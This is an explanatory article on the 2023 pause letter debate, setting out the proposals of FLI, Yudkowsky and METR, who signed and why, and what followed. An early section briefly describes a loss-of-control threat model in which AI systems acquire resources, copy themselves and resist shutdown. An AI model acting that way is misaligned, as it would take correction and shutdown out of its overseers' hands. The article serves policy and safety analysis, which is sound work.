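# How AI safety researchers divided over the 2023 pause letter and calls to halt AI training

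## The people, organizations and terms in the 2023 debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On the day the letter became public, TIME ran an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, who wanted an indefinite worldwide stop. FLI and Yudkowsky agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, as did many of the researchers and company leaders who refused to join either call. They have continued to disagree over whether, when and how to halt AI training, within a small number of organizations whose staff, donors and families overlapped.

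### Training, compute and the frontier

A language model such as GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, or weights. Its developer sets them in a training run, in which computers feed the model text, compare its guess at each next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later guesses. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level at the time. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but is far behind it now.

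The advocates of a stop wanted to halt training but leave products already on the market alone. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said its call concerned "a very small pool of actors", the few developers able to carry out the largest runs. It added that most researchers regarded a run's total computation as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. A pause could therefore exempt projects below some threshold of compute.

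Hardware makes such a threshold easier to police. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, published in *Fortune* on the day the letter became public, Kahn (2023) noted that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of specialized chips used to train it. These chips, known as GPUs, are expensive physical goods, and the large clusters needed for a frontier run are hard to hide. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for governments to track every GPU sold and cap the compute anyone could use in training.

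Limiting compute is an imperfect way to limit what AI models can do. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model over time, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall over the years. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to tools, prompting it better or training it further on particular tasks. METR, then called ARC Evals, counted such improvements as part of "scaling" in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

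### The shared worry

All the proposals respond to the fear that people will lose control of AI. Researchers call the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend the alignment problem. Developers may build systems more capable than people before they solve it, and people might then be unable to correct those systems or shut them down. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists this fear alongside others, such as propaganda and the loss of jobs. METR described a more specific version, in which AI systems acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles until shutting them down becomes impractical. Some critics of the letter, among them the linguist Emily Bender, rejected the premise and saw the danger in concentrated power and a damaged information ecosystem. Their dispute with the letter was separate from the one among people who accepted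 the premise but disagreed about what to do.

### The organizations and where they stood in March 2023

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded FLI in 2014. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became a donor to AI safety work and an investor in AI companies. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits.

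Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original plan was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). By December 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research program had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called a six-month moratorium better than none but did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Later that year, MIRI adopted an international halt as its objective.

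The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a research nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Its team ARC Evals tested models for dangerous abilities. The team left ARC to become a separate nonprofit and announced its new name, METR, on 4 December 2023. METR had no common position on a pause, and later wrote that its staff's views varied.

Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, a smaller AI laboratory, signed the letter. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

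Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker and a major funder of AI safety research. In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who had long led it, was shifting his work to safety standards that companies would at first apply to themselves. He has also written that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his alone. As his case shows, the policy a person works on may not be the one he considers ideal.

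Three companies had the most to lose from a pause. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and had since taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. FLI's letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that limits on the growth of training compute might become important at some point. According to Kahn, neither OpenAI nor Google, whose parent company owned the laboratory DeepMind, had commented by 29 March. Anthropic, which researchers from OpenAI had founded in 2021, told him that debate about different approaches to safety was helpful, but neither backed nor opposed the pause. Two months later the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

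### Money, marriage and employment

Some of the same people founded, funded or helped govern several of these organizations. Tallinn is the clearest example among the pause's supporters. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as a co-founder of FLI, a board member of the Center for AI Safety and a former investor director of DeepMind. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and took part in the next one, of $580 million. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed the letter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, co-founded OpenAI and was its largest early donor before he broke with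 it in 2018.

The people around Open Philanthropy were more closely connected. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI General Support*, 2017), and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he served until 2021. At the time of the grant he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela, who had by then married Karnofsky, is president. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who later led Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety work.

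The ties matter most for the proposal that ARC Evals published in September 2023, under which a company stops only when tests show a danger that it cannot handle. METR credited Christiano with much of the proposal's intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with its framing. People in the field publicly objected to Karnofsky that self-regulation can easily become a way for companies to look responsible and avoid laws, and that his household owned shares in the companies concerned. He replied that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of those shares if it had any effect, and he left readers to decide how much weight to give the conflict. This exchange does not settle whether the proposal was a good one. The pause letter also had an Anthropic investor behind it, so the debate was not simply between outside campaigners and AI companies.

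### Chronology

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 29 March 2023: FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause becomes public.
- 29 March 2023: TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite halt.
- 30 May 2023: The extinction statement appears, with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals publishes its proposal for responsible scaling policies.
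- January 2024: MIRI announces that policy and public communication will take priority over research.
- 22 October 2025: FLI's Statement on Superintelligence becomes public.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the means to slow AI development.

Two of these dates differ from those on FLI's website, which gives 22 March for the letter and 22 September for the 2025 statement. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that the letter had come out that day. The forum user plex shared the 2025 statement on 22 October in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Counts of the 2026 letter's signers also vary. Its website lists 1,171, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher figure the day after publication.

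### The four proposals

People in this debate often use "pause" for several different policies, and some apparent disagreements come from that. Four proposals need separate names.

A temporary pause stops some training for a stated minimum time. An indefinite halt, or shutdown, has no end date and lasts until people understand how to make the systems safe. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if capability evaluations show dangers that existing protections cannot handle. These tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. A developer writes its commitment into a responsible scaling policy (RSP), describing which capabilities it can handle safely and when it would stop scaling or deploying.

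A conditional prohibition is a ban that lasts until named conditions are met. The 2025 example concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the full wording.

| Proposal | Main text | What stops | For how long | Who enforces | What ends it |
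|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, in a public and verifiable way; governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | The end of the agreed period, during which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules |
| Indefinite halt | Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs worldwide, including those of governments and militaries | No end date | States, through international agreements, the tracking of chips and, in the last resort, force | No specific test; the halt lasts until people understand how to build such systems safely |
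| Conditional pause | METR, September 2023 | One developer's scaling or deployment, once its models pass a limit that its protections cannot handle | As long as the protections fall short | The developer itself, with room for outside scrutiny | Adequate protections |
| Conditional prohibition | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | No enforcer named | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

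The proposals differ in what happens when nobody knows whether the next model is dangerous. Under a conditional pause, training continues until an evaluation finds a problem, so it also continues if the evaluation misses a danger. METR acknowledged that the science of such evaluations was very new and that reliable warning signs might be hard to find. Under a conditional prohibition, the ban stays in place while the uncertainty lasts. Which proposal seems reasonable to someone therefore depends partly on how much they trust evaluations, apart from how likely they think catastrophe is.

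The proposals also differ in how many developers have to agree. One company can adopt an RSP by itself and on short notice. METR counted this among the advantages of RSPs, but said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation. FLI wanted its pause to include every key actor. Yudkowsky's halt required agreement among states, with no exceptions.

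METR wrote that if AI became capable of causing human extinction, adequate protection might require major scientific advances that could take a long and unpredictable time. In that case, the conditional pause in a responsible scaling policy (RSP) might commit its developer to stop indefinitely. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that the time to stop had already come and that everyone had to stop.

The 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not fit any of the four rows. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. MIRI had described a similar fallback, which it called an "off switch", in January 2024. It said that governments lacking the will for a moratorium could at least build the legal and technical capacity to impose one later.

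## What the six-month pause letter asked for

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write and adopt safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

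FLI also wanted developers to work on making existing systems more accurate, robust and interpretable. It called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Most of the later argument was about the pause and the protocols, because FLI had left several of their terms undefined.

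### The date and an early draft

FLI dates the letter 22 March 2023, a week before it became public. An announcement from Montreal that PR Newswire (2023) distributed on 29 March describes Yoshua Bengio and others as signing it "today". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* already gave the letter's date as 22 March on 31 March, so the earlier date is not an error introduced later on the website. The Future of Life Institute explained in its FAQ that the letter had been under embargo and that someone had shared it on social media too early. The leak also let people add false names before FLI was ready to check them. The 22 March date is probably that of the text FLI sent privately to prospective signers.

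The text also changed that week. The WIRED article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted a draft that included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to be paused. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5. The final letter names no project, so readers had to infer whose training FLI wanted to stop.

### Which training, and whose

Applying the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" required a measure of power and a value for GPT-4. FLI provided neither, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Outsiders could test a finished model against GPT-4, but they could not tell beforehand whether a planned training run would produce a stronger one, and the laboratory planning the run could not be sure either.

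In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute changed the wording to models "larger than GPT-4" but gave no number for the compute threshold it suggested. Two weeks later, its brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), included an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute to train as the next closest model, Google's Minerva. If he was right, a threshold at GPT-4's level would have let Google train a model with several times Minerva's compute, while stopping OpenAI from training one with more compute than GPT-4.

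FLI did not list the "key actors" either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the letter line by line in the days after it appeared, thought that at most four places could train a system above GPT-4 within six months. The letter's only provision for a case where three of them agree and the fourth refuses is its call for governments to step in.

The proposed pause applied only to training, so the few laboratories affected could have carried on with most of their work. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that they could still collect data, refine their existing models, improve their methods and connect the models to other software. They could also use the idle compute for GPT-4 and its equivalents. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the overall pace of development, because a GPT-5 begun six months late would benefit from almost six months of further progress.

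Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the same gap. At an event at MIT on 13 April, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues FLI had left out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plug-ins, which gave GPT-4 access to the internet and to other programs. Altman had an obvious interest in finding fault with the letter, but its text supports him on this point.

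### Verification and the government moratorium

The Future of Life Institute did not explain in the letter how anyone could verify a halt, as WIRED's reporters noted on the first day. It began to answer that question in its April brief, proposing that governments monitor compute use in data centers, that sellers of chips and cloud computing check who their customers are, and that software built into chips alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs. Governments would have had to build most of this first, so during a pause beginning in March 2023, the public would have had to rely largely on the companies' own reports.

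The sentence about a moratorium gives just as little detail. FLI did not say which governments should act, under what law, or how long they should wait for the laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz defended the letter to people who distrusted regulation. He pointed out that it asked the laboratories to agree among themselves, and that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this first step. His account of that step is fair, but everyone who signed also endorsed a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause.

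FLI itself soon put less weight on it. The April brief has seven recommendations for governments:

- mandatory audits and certification by third parties
- control over access to large amounts of compute
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm
- measures against leaks of models
- more public funding for safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

The recommendations do not include a moratorium. The one on compute comes closest, since it would require developers to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before using enough chips for a very large training run. A government could have used that requirement to stop particular runs without declaring a general halt.

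### How long "at least 6 months" could last

The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no maximum. Some people refused to sign because they doubted that anyone could write adequate protocols in six months and did not want to endorse that schedule. Others answered that the wording already allowed for a longer pause, and that anyone who thought the protocols impossible could read the letter as a call for an indefinite one.

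FLI's later statements support both readings. In its FAQ, FLI dropped "at least" and wrote of a pause "for 6 months", and its newsletter of the same day asked laboratories to pause "temporarily". But FLI also conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It went further in its April brief, describing its request as a pause until laboratories "have protocols in place" to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. A pause that lasts until FLI's conditions are met is close to the conditional prohibition it proposed in 2025.

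The shorter reading still fits the letter itself more naturally. FLI named no body that could extend the pause and no test for doing so. The pause depended on the laboratories' consent, so they would have had to agree again to continue it after six months.

### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrowed the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" from criminal trials and placed the prosecution's burden of proof on developers. In a footnote, FLI cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is weaker because a regulator can accept a known risk as reasonable in view of the benefits, whereas FLI's wording requires developers to dispel every reasonable doubt about safety. The letter also said that people should develop powerful systems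 only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter, but his biggest worry was its burden of proof. He thought this came close to a de facto ban and was heavier than what American regulators impose on drugs or nuclear power. He considered it reasonable to want a full halt, but preferred that people who wanted one ask for it openly. His own version would have required developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. His version also required certainty, but on a much narrower question, since developers would not have had to show that the system was good for society. Developers had no accepted way to meet even this narrower standard in 2023, so his version might also have delayed a frontier model for a long time.

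The April brief sets a softer standard alongside the strict one. Auditors would certify a system for release once its developer had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk and disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", with procedures for limiting harm. The Future of Life Institute may have meant the strict standard for ending the pause and the softer one for permanent law, but it did not say so. On that interpretation, a regulator could approve the release of a system that nobody should have trained yet under the terms of the pause.

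### Propaganda, jobs and loss of control

In the letter, FLI gave its reasons for a pause as a series of unranked questions. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization.

A pause in training would not have affected all four risks equally. GPT-4 was already on sale and would have remained available, so people could have kept using it to produce propaganda. Loss of control is mainly a danger from more capable systems, which the pause would have delayed. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that FLI had conflated two worries that need very different remedies. He was confident that it had done so deliberately, because a pause in training was the only readily available step toward addressing both.

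The Future of Life Institute responded in its FAQ to the question of whether it was neglecting present harms, saying that people could be concerned about both present and future harms. That answers a charge of indifference but does not explain how a pause in training would reduce misinformation. The April brief is better on this point because it proposes separate measures for separate problems. For instance, it recommends methods for tracing the origin of online content and laws requiring disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot, and governments could adopt either without a pause.

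### A smaller model that beats GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, a laboratory could plausibly have found a better training method and used it to build a model that was smaller than GPT-4 but outperformed it. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman told an MIT audience the era of ever larger models was ending and developers would make them better in other ways. He cared about increasing capability rapidly, whatever the number of parameters.

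Whether the pause covers this model depends on which FLI statement one applies. The last is from FLI president Max Tegmark's interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*.

| Statement | What the pause applies to | Does it cover the smaller, better model? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, FAQ, first answer | Models "larger than GPT-4" | No |
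| Future of Life Institute, FAQ, on measuring power | Training runs above some threshold of compute | Only if the run exceeds the threshold |
| Future of Life Institute, April brief | Experiments that scale up both the size and the general capabilities of the most powerful systems | Probably not |
| Tegmark to Albergotti, September | "Ever more gigantic models" | No |

The two answers in the FAQ can conflict because a model's size does not determine how much compute its training uses. Training a small model on enough data can use more compute than training a larger one.

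On its plain wording, the letter does cover the model, but a laboratory could hardly have followed that wording, because it would learn that it had broken the pause only after training and testing the model. A limit on compute is more practical because a laboratory can check it before a run begins, but it misses efficient models. FLI acknowledged in the April brief that better algorithms would reduce the resources needed for training. Tegmark's own description of the pause left out smaller models, yet when Albergotti asked him whether the trend towards them was encouraging, he answered that it made everything "even more scary" and compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

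### What happened to the request

No laboratory adopted the pause. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and that competition had intensified.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. On 29 March it denied that it was training GPT-5, and at MIT Altman said it would not do so "for some time". On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close", The Decoder reported. If these statements were accurate, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 at any point in the six months to late September, for its own reasons and without agreeing to a pause. But the statements concern only GPT-5, and nobody outside the company verified them. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from Nvidia's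 graphics card sales that OpenAI was already training the model.

Google was working on Gemini in the same months. The Decoder expected Gemini to come out later in 2023 and to be Google's most powerful system to date, but did not report when its training began. These reports do not show what Anthropic was training. Other companies were also entering the field. Amazon announced its Titan models in April, and Elon Musk, who had just signed the letter, had reportedly founded a company called X.AI and bought thousands of GPUs, according to Meyer. The proposed pause would have allowed both steps, since it left every developer free to catch up with GPT-4.

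Governments did not impose a moratorium either. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group whose director had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist", though it was part of the reason they promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built.

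By September, the Future of Life Institute was calling for different measures: registration of large concentrations of compute, audits, and licenses that developers would need before deploying powerful systems. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how one might occur.

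After the six months had passed, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In the FAQ, written two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute had instead said its "central hope" was that the companies would stop racing and use the pause to coordinate.

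## Who signed the pause letter, who declined, and why

Others besides Tegmark signed the letter without expecting the laboratories to pause. Some signers wanted the pause and thought it worth asking for, while others mainly wanted governments and the public to start discussing one. Some of those who did not sign had read the letter and rejected it. Others said nothing, in at least one case because of an employer. The list of names does not show these differences, so the explanations people gave at the time are better evidence, although several prominent people never gave one.

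### The count and the false names

Kahn reported more than 1,100 signers on 29 March 2023, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. In an FAQ dated the same day as the Reuters report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed, more than 3,300 people in those two groups alone. FLI had a backlog of names to process that week and described the FAQ as a live document, so its figures may come from a later count than Reuters'.

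The totals for later dates also conflict. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026, though people could still sign. The larger figure probably included everyone who had filled in the form, and the smaller one only the names that FLI had checked and published.

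Signatures had to be checked because the form at first added names to the public list without review. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was briefly listed although he had not signed. A fake entry for Xi Jinping included three decorations after his name and misspelled "People's Republic". FLI staff seem to have deleted such entries as they noticed them, but by then LeCun had heard that he was on the list, and people were sharing the fakes as a reason to distrust the other signatures.

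On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, someone who had helped run an earlier petition described a simple alternative used there, in which two organizers read every name before adding it and held back any they were unsure about. They estimated that checking some of the emails would have delayed adding the best-known signers by 6 to 48 hours. FLI stopped adding names while it dealt with the problem, then began validating email addresses. FLI later said in its FAQ that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

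Under its current rules for open letters, the Future of Life Institute calls a signature verified if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has declared it publicly. Other published names go through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of its vetting team. These checks can establish that a person exists and meant to sign, but they provide little evidence of expertise, so the total of 31,810 measures public support rather than the number of AI researchers who signed.

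### Signers who wanted AI development to slow down

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised FLI on the letter's text. FLI said the other signers had no part in writing it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Bengio backed a pause to allow time for reflection and research. Russell was concerned that later models might be able to form and carry out complex plans, which GPT-4 could do only to a limited extent.

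A month after signing, Max Tegmark told the podcast host Lex Fridman that commercial and international rivalry was pushing companies into a race they could not avoid. On this view, a pause would help the companies too, since each could slow down without losing to the others. FLI argued the same in its FAQ, saying it believed the laboratories themselves would like a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported several others' reasons in his roundup of reactions, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Jaan Tallinn had explained the letter on the BBC, and Mowshowitz took him to be endorsing it because of the risk to human survival. Nate Soares of MIRI signed because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction, but he thought it did not go far enough, and he endorsed Yudkowsky's TIME article more fully. Connor Leahy signed because he considered the letter a good reality check, though he disagreed with parts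 of it.

Soares and Yudkowsky belonged to the same institute and both thought the letter's request was too weak, but only Soares signed. They disagreed about what signing commits a person to, so sorting people by signature alone would put them on opposite sides.

Mowshowitz also listed Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, among the people in favor, but gave no reason for her support. At least one safety researcher at a leading laboratory was therefore willing to sign a request that would have affected her employer, though her signature alone does not show whether she wanted the pause itself or the debate that might follow.

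Some less famous signers said more plainly that they wanted time. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *FLI open letter* (2023) that he strongly supported the letter, arguing that American companies were imposing a catastrophic risk on the 96 percent of humanity outside the United States without their consent. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, told Struckman and Kupiec that slowing down would give people more time to prepare.

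Critics suspected some signers of commercial motives. One LessWrong user complained that most of them had lost to OpenAI and would not have signed if they had been winning. The complaint is somewhat plausible for Elon Musk, who was preparing his own AI company. Emad Mostaque ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and Leahy also led an AI company. Neither company was likely to train a model beyond GPT-4 within six months, so both men would have given up little by supporting the pause. Commercial motives do not explain why so many university researchers signed.

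### Signers who wanted a debate

One signer wrote on LessWrong that they had signed to move the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed. They wanted the government and the public to start thinking about whether and how to regulate AI. They added that they might not have signed if they had thought the letter would produce a pause, which they did not consider the wisest move at that point.

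One person who helped bring about the letter also wanted to make it common knowledge that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4. A fear is easier to voice when people know that others share it, and a letter can spread that knowledge even if every laboratory ignores it.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, tried to find out how common such motives were. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, who were more likely to reply to an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses. They interviewed 21 of the respondents, requesting half an hour from each, and the others answered written questions. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published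 a summary.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI was asking for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he expected the names at the top of the list of signers to have a public impact. One of the signers had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected a pause, and he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

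They did agree that companies were developing and releasing AI too fast. They hoped the letter would reach developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, put his hope in regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures would change anything by themselves. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

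Most of the respondents were also less worried about extinction than FLI was, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. They talked more about false information, lost jobs, concentrated power and models whose workings nobody understands. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1 percent chance that they would wipe out humanity.

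Some people who doubted the pause were still open to strict regulation. Vardi and Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, both raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though they were not equally certain about it. Such rules would restrict developers far more than a six-month stop to some training. None of the respondents thought AI could be left entirely to the free market.

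The study is small and not peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and the sampling method favored early signers, people with public addresses and people at MIT. The students wrote it for a university course and let interviewees approve how it represented them. The interviews took place after several weeks in which no laboratory had paused, so some people may have remembered being more skeptical than they were. The study cannot establish what share of all signers wanted a pause, but it does show that a good number of the early, expert signers, whose names gave the letter its credibility, did not.

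### People who refused

Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. Other people who feared advanced AI refused for quite different reasons.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought FLI had chosen the wrong target. He expected dangerous AI eventually and wanted to delay it, but he believed new research ideas would bring it closer more than larger training runs would. He thought a ban on scaling would push developers toward that research as they looked for ways to get more from a fixed amount of compute. He acknowledged that the letter might do some indirect good, for example as practice for a later pause, and said he did not judge those who signed.

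Matthew Barnett, another researcher, thought the letter was quite bad and possibly harmful on balance. Mowshowitz replied to him about the loss of OpenAI's lead, the vague conditions for resuming, and an overhang, the unused hardware or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Mowshowitz found the critique thoughtful and shared Barnett's reluctance to support an empty gesture, but he thought the pause had enough substance. Katja Grace wrote a long response to Barnett and was leaning toward signing at the time.

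Others disagreed about the technology or the timing. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, did not expect language models to lead to human-level AI and regarded them as a distraction from work that might, so she saw no reason to slow them down. Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that asking for a pause in 2023 was premature and would make people less willing to listen to a later alarm. The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk from such AI and observed that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety".

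One LessWrong user who declined to sign thought a six-month pause would be "pretty good if attained" and was willing to sign a narrower letter that asked only for that. They objected to the rest of the letter, especially to giving governments a large and vague role after what they considered a poor response to Covid. They also doubted that anyone could write the safety protocols and did not want to endorse a claim they thought was false. They reread the letter after a night's sleep and still declined.

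This person wanted the pause but refused to sign, while the signer who hoped to move the Overton window did not want a pause. Counting signatures as support for the pause would misclassify both. Their disagreement was about how literally to take an open letter and had nothing to do with how dangerous they thought AI was. The Future of Life Institute took the looser view, writing in its FAQ that signers need not agree with every part.

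Sam Altman also counts among those who declined, because he publicly objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He did not say that AI was safe or that no pause could be justified. His company had the most to lose, and he did not specify what sort of pause he would have accepted.

It is harder to establish whether Paul Christiano signed. The short lists of prominent signers that circulated in the first days do not include him, but that does not prove that he declined. Critics later accused him of silence about stopping AI development. He did write later in 2023 that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause on frontier development could reduce the risk significantly. He also thought that it would have large drawbacks and that governments were unlikely to adopt it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was discussing a different and much stronger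 proposal than the letter's six-month pause, so his comments do not show what he thought of the letter.

### What the laboratories did not say

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, did not sign and gave no public reason at the time. In a 2022 interview, the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. He answered "Potentially" and linked the question to how close researchers had come to more advanced systems. He accepted the idea in principle, but his answer does not show whether he thought the time had come by March 2023.

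In April, forum members published *Request to AGI organizations*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any task. The members knew of no statement from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic responding to the letter or to Yudkowsky's article. They asked each company to work out its view on a pause and publish it, preferably with its leaders' endorsement, and to encourage employees to share their personal views.

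A useful answer could be conditional. One company might say that it would support a pause under certain conditions, and another that it would stop if a named competitor accepted certain terms. Such statements could help the companies coordinate by showing each what the others needed. Under the request, a company that thought it wiser to say nothing yet could announce that and say when it expected to give an update.

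Among the letter's signers, the same people first counted seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind, one research scientist from OpenAI and nobody from Anthropic. A reader questioned the OpenAI name because they could find no professional profile linking that person to the company, and the list had already contained false names. The OpenAI count then became "probably 0", and the other two stayed the same.

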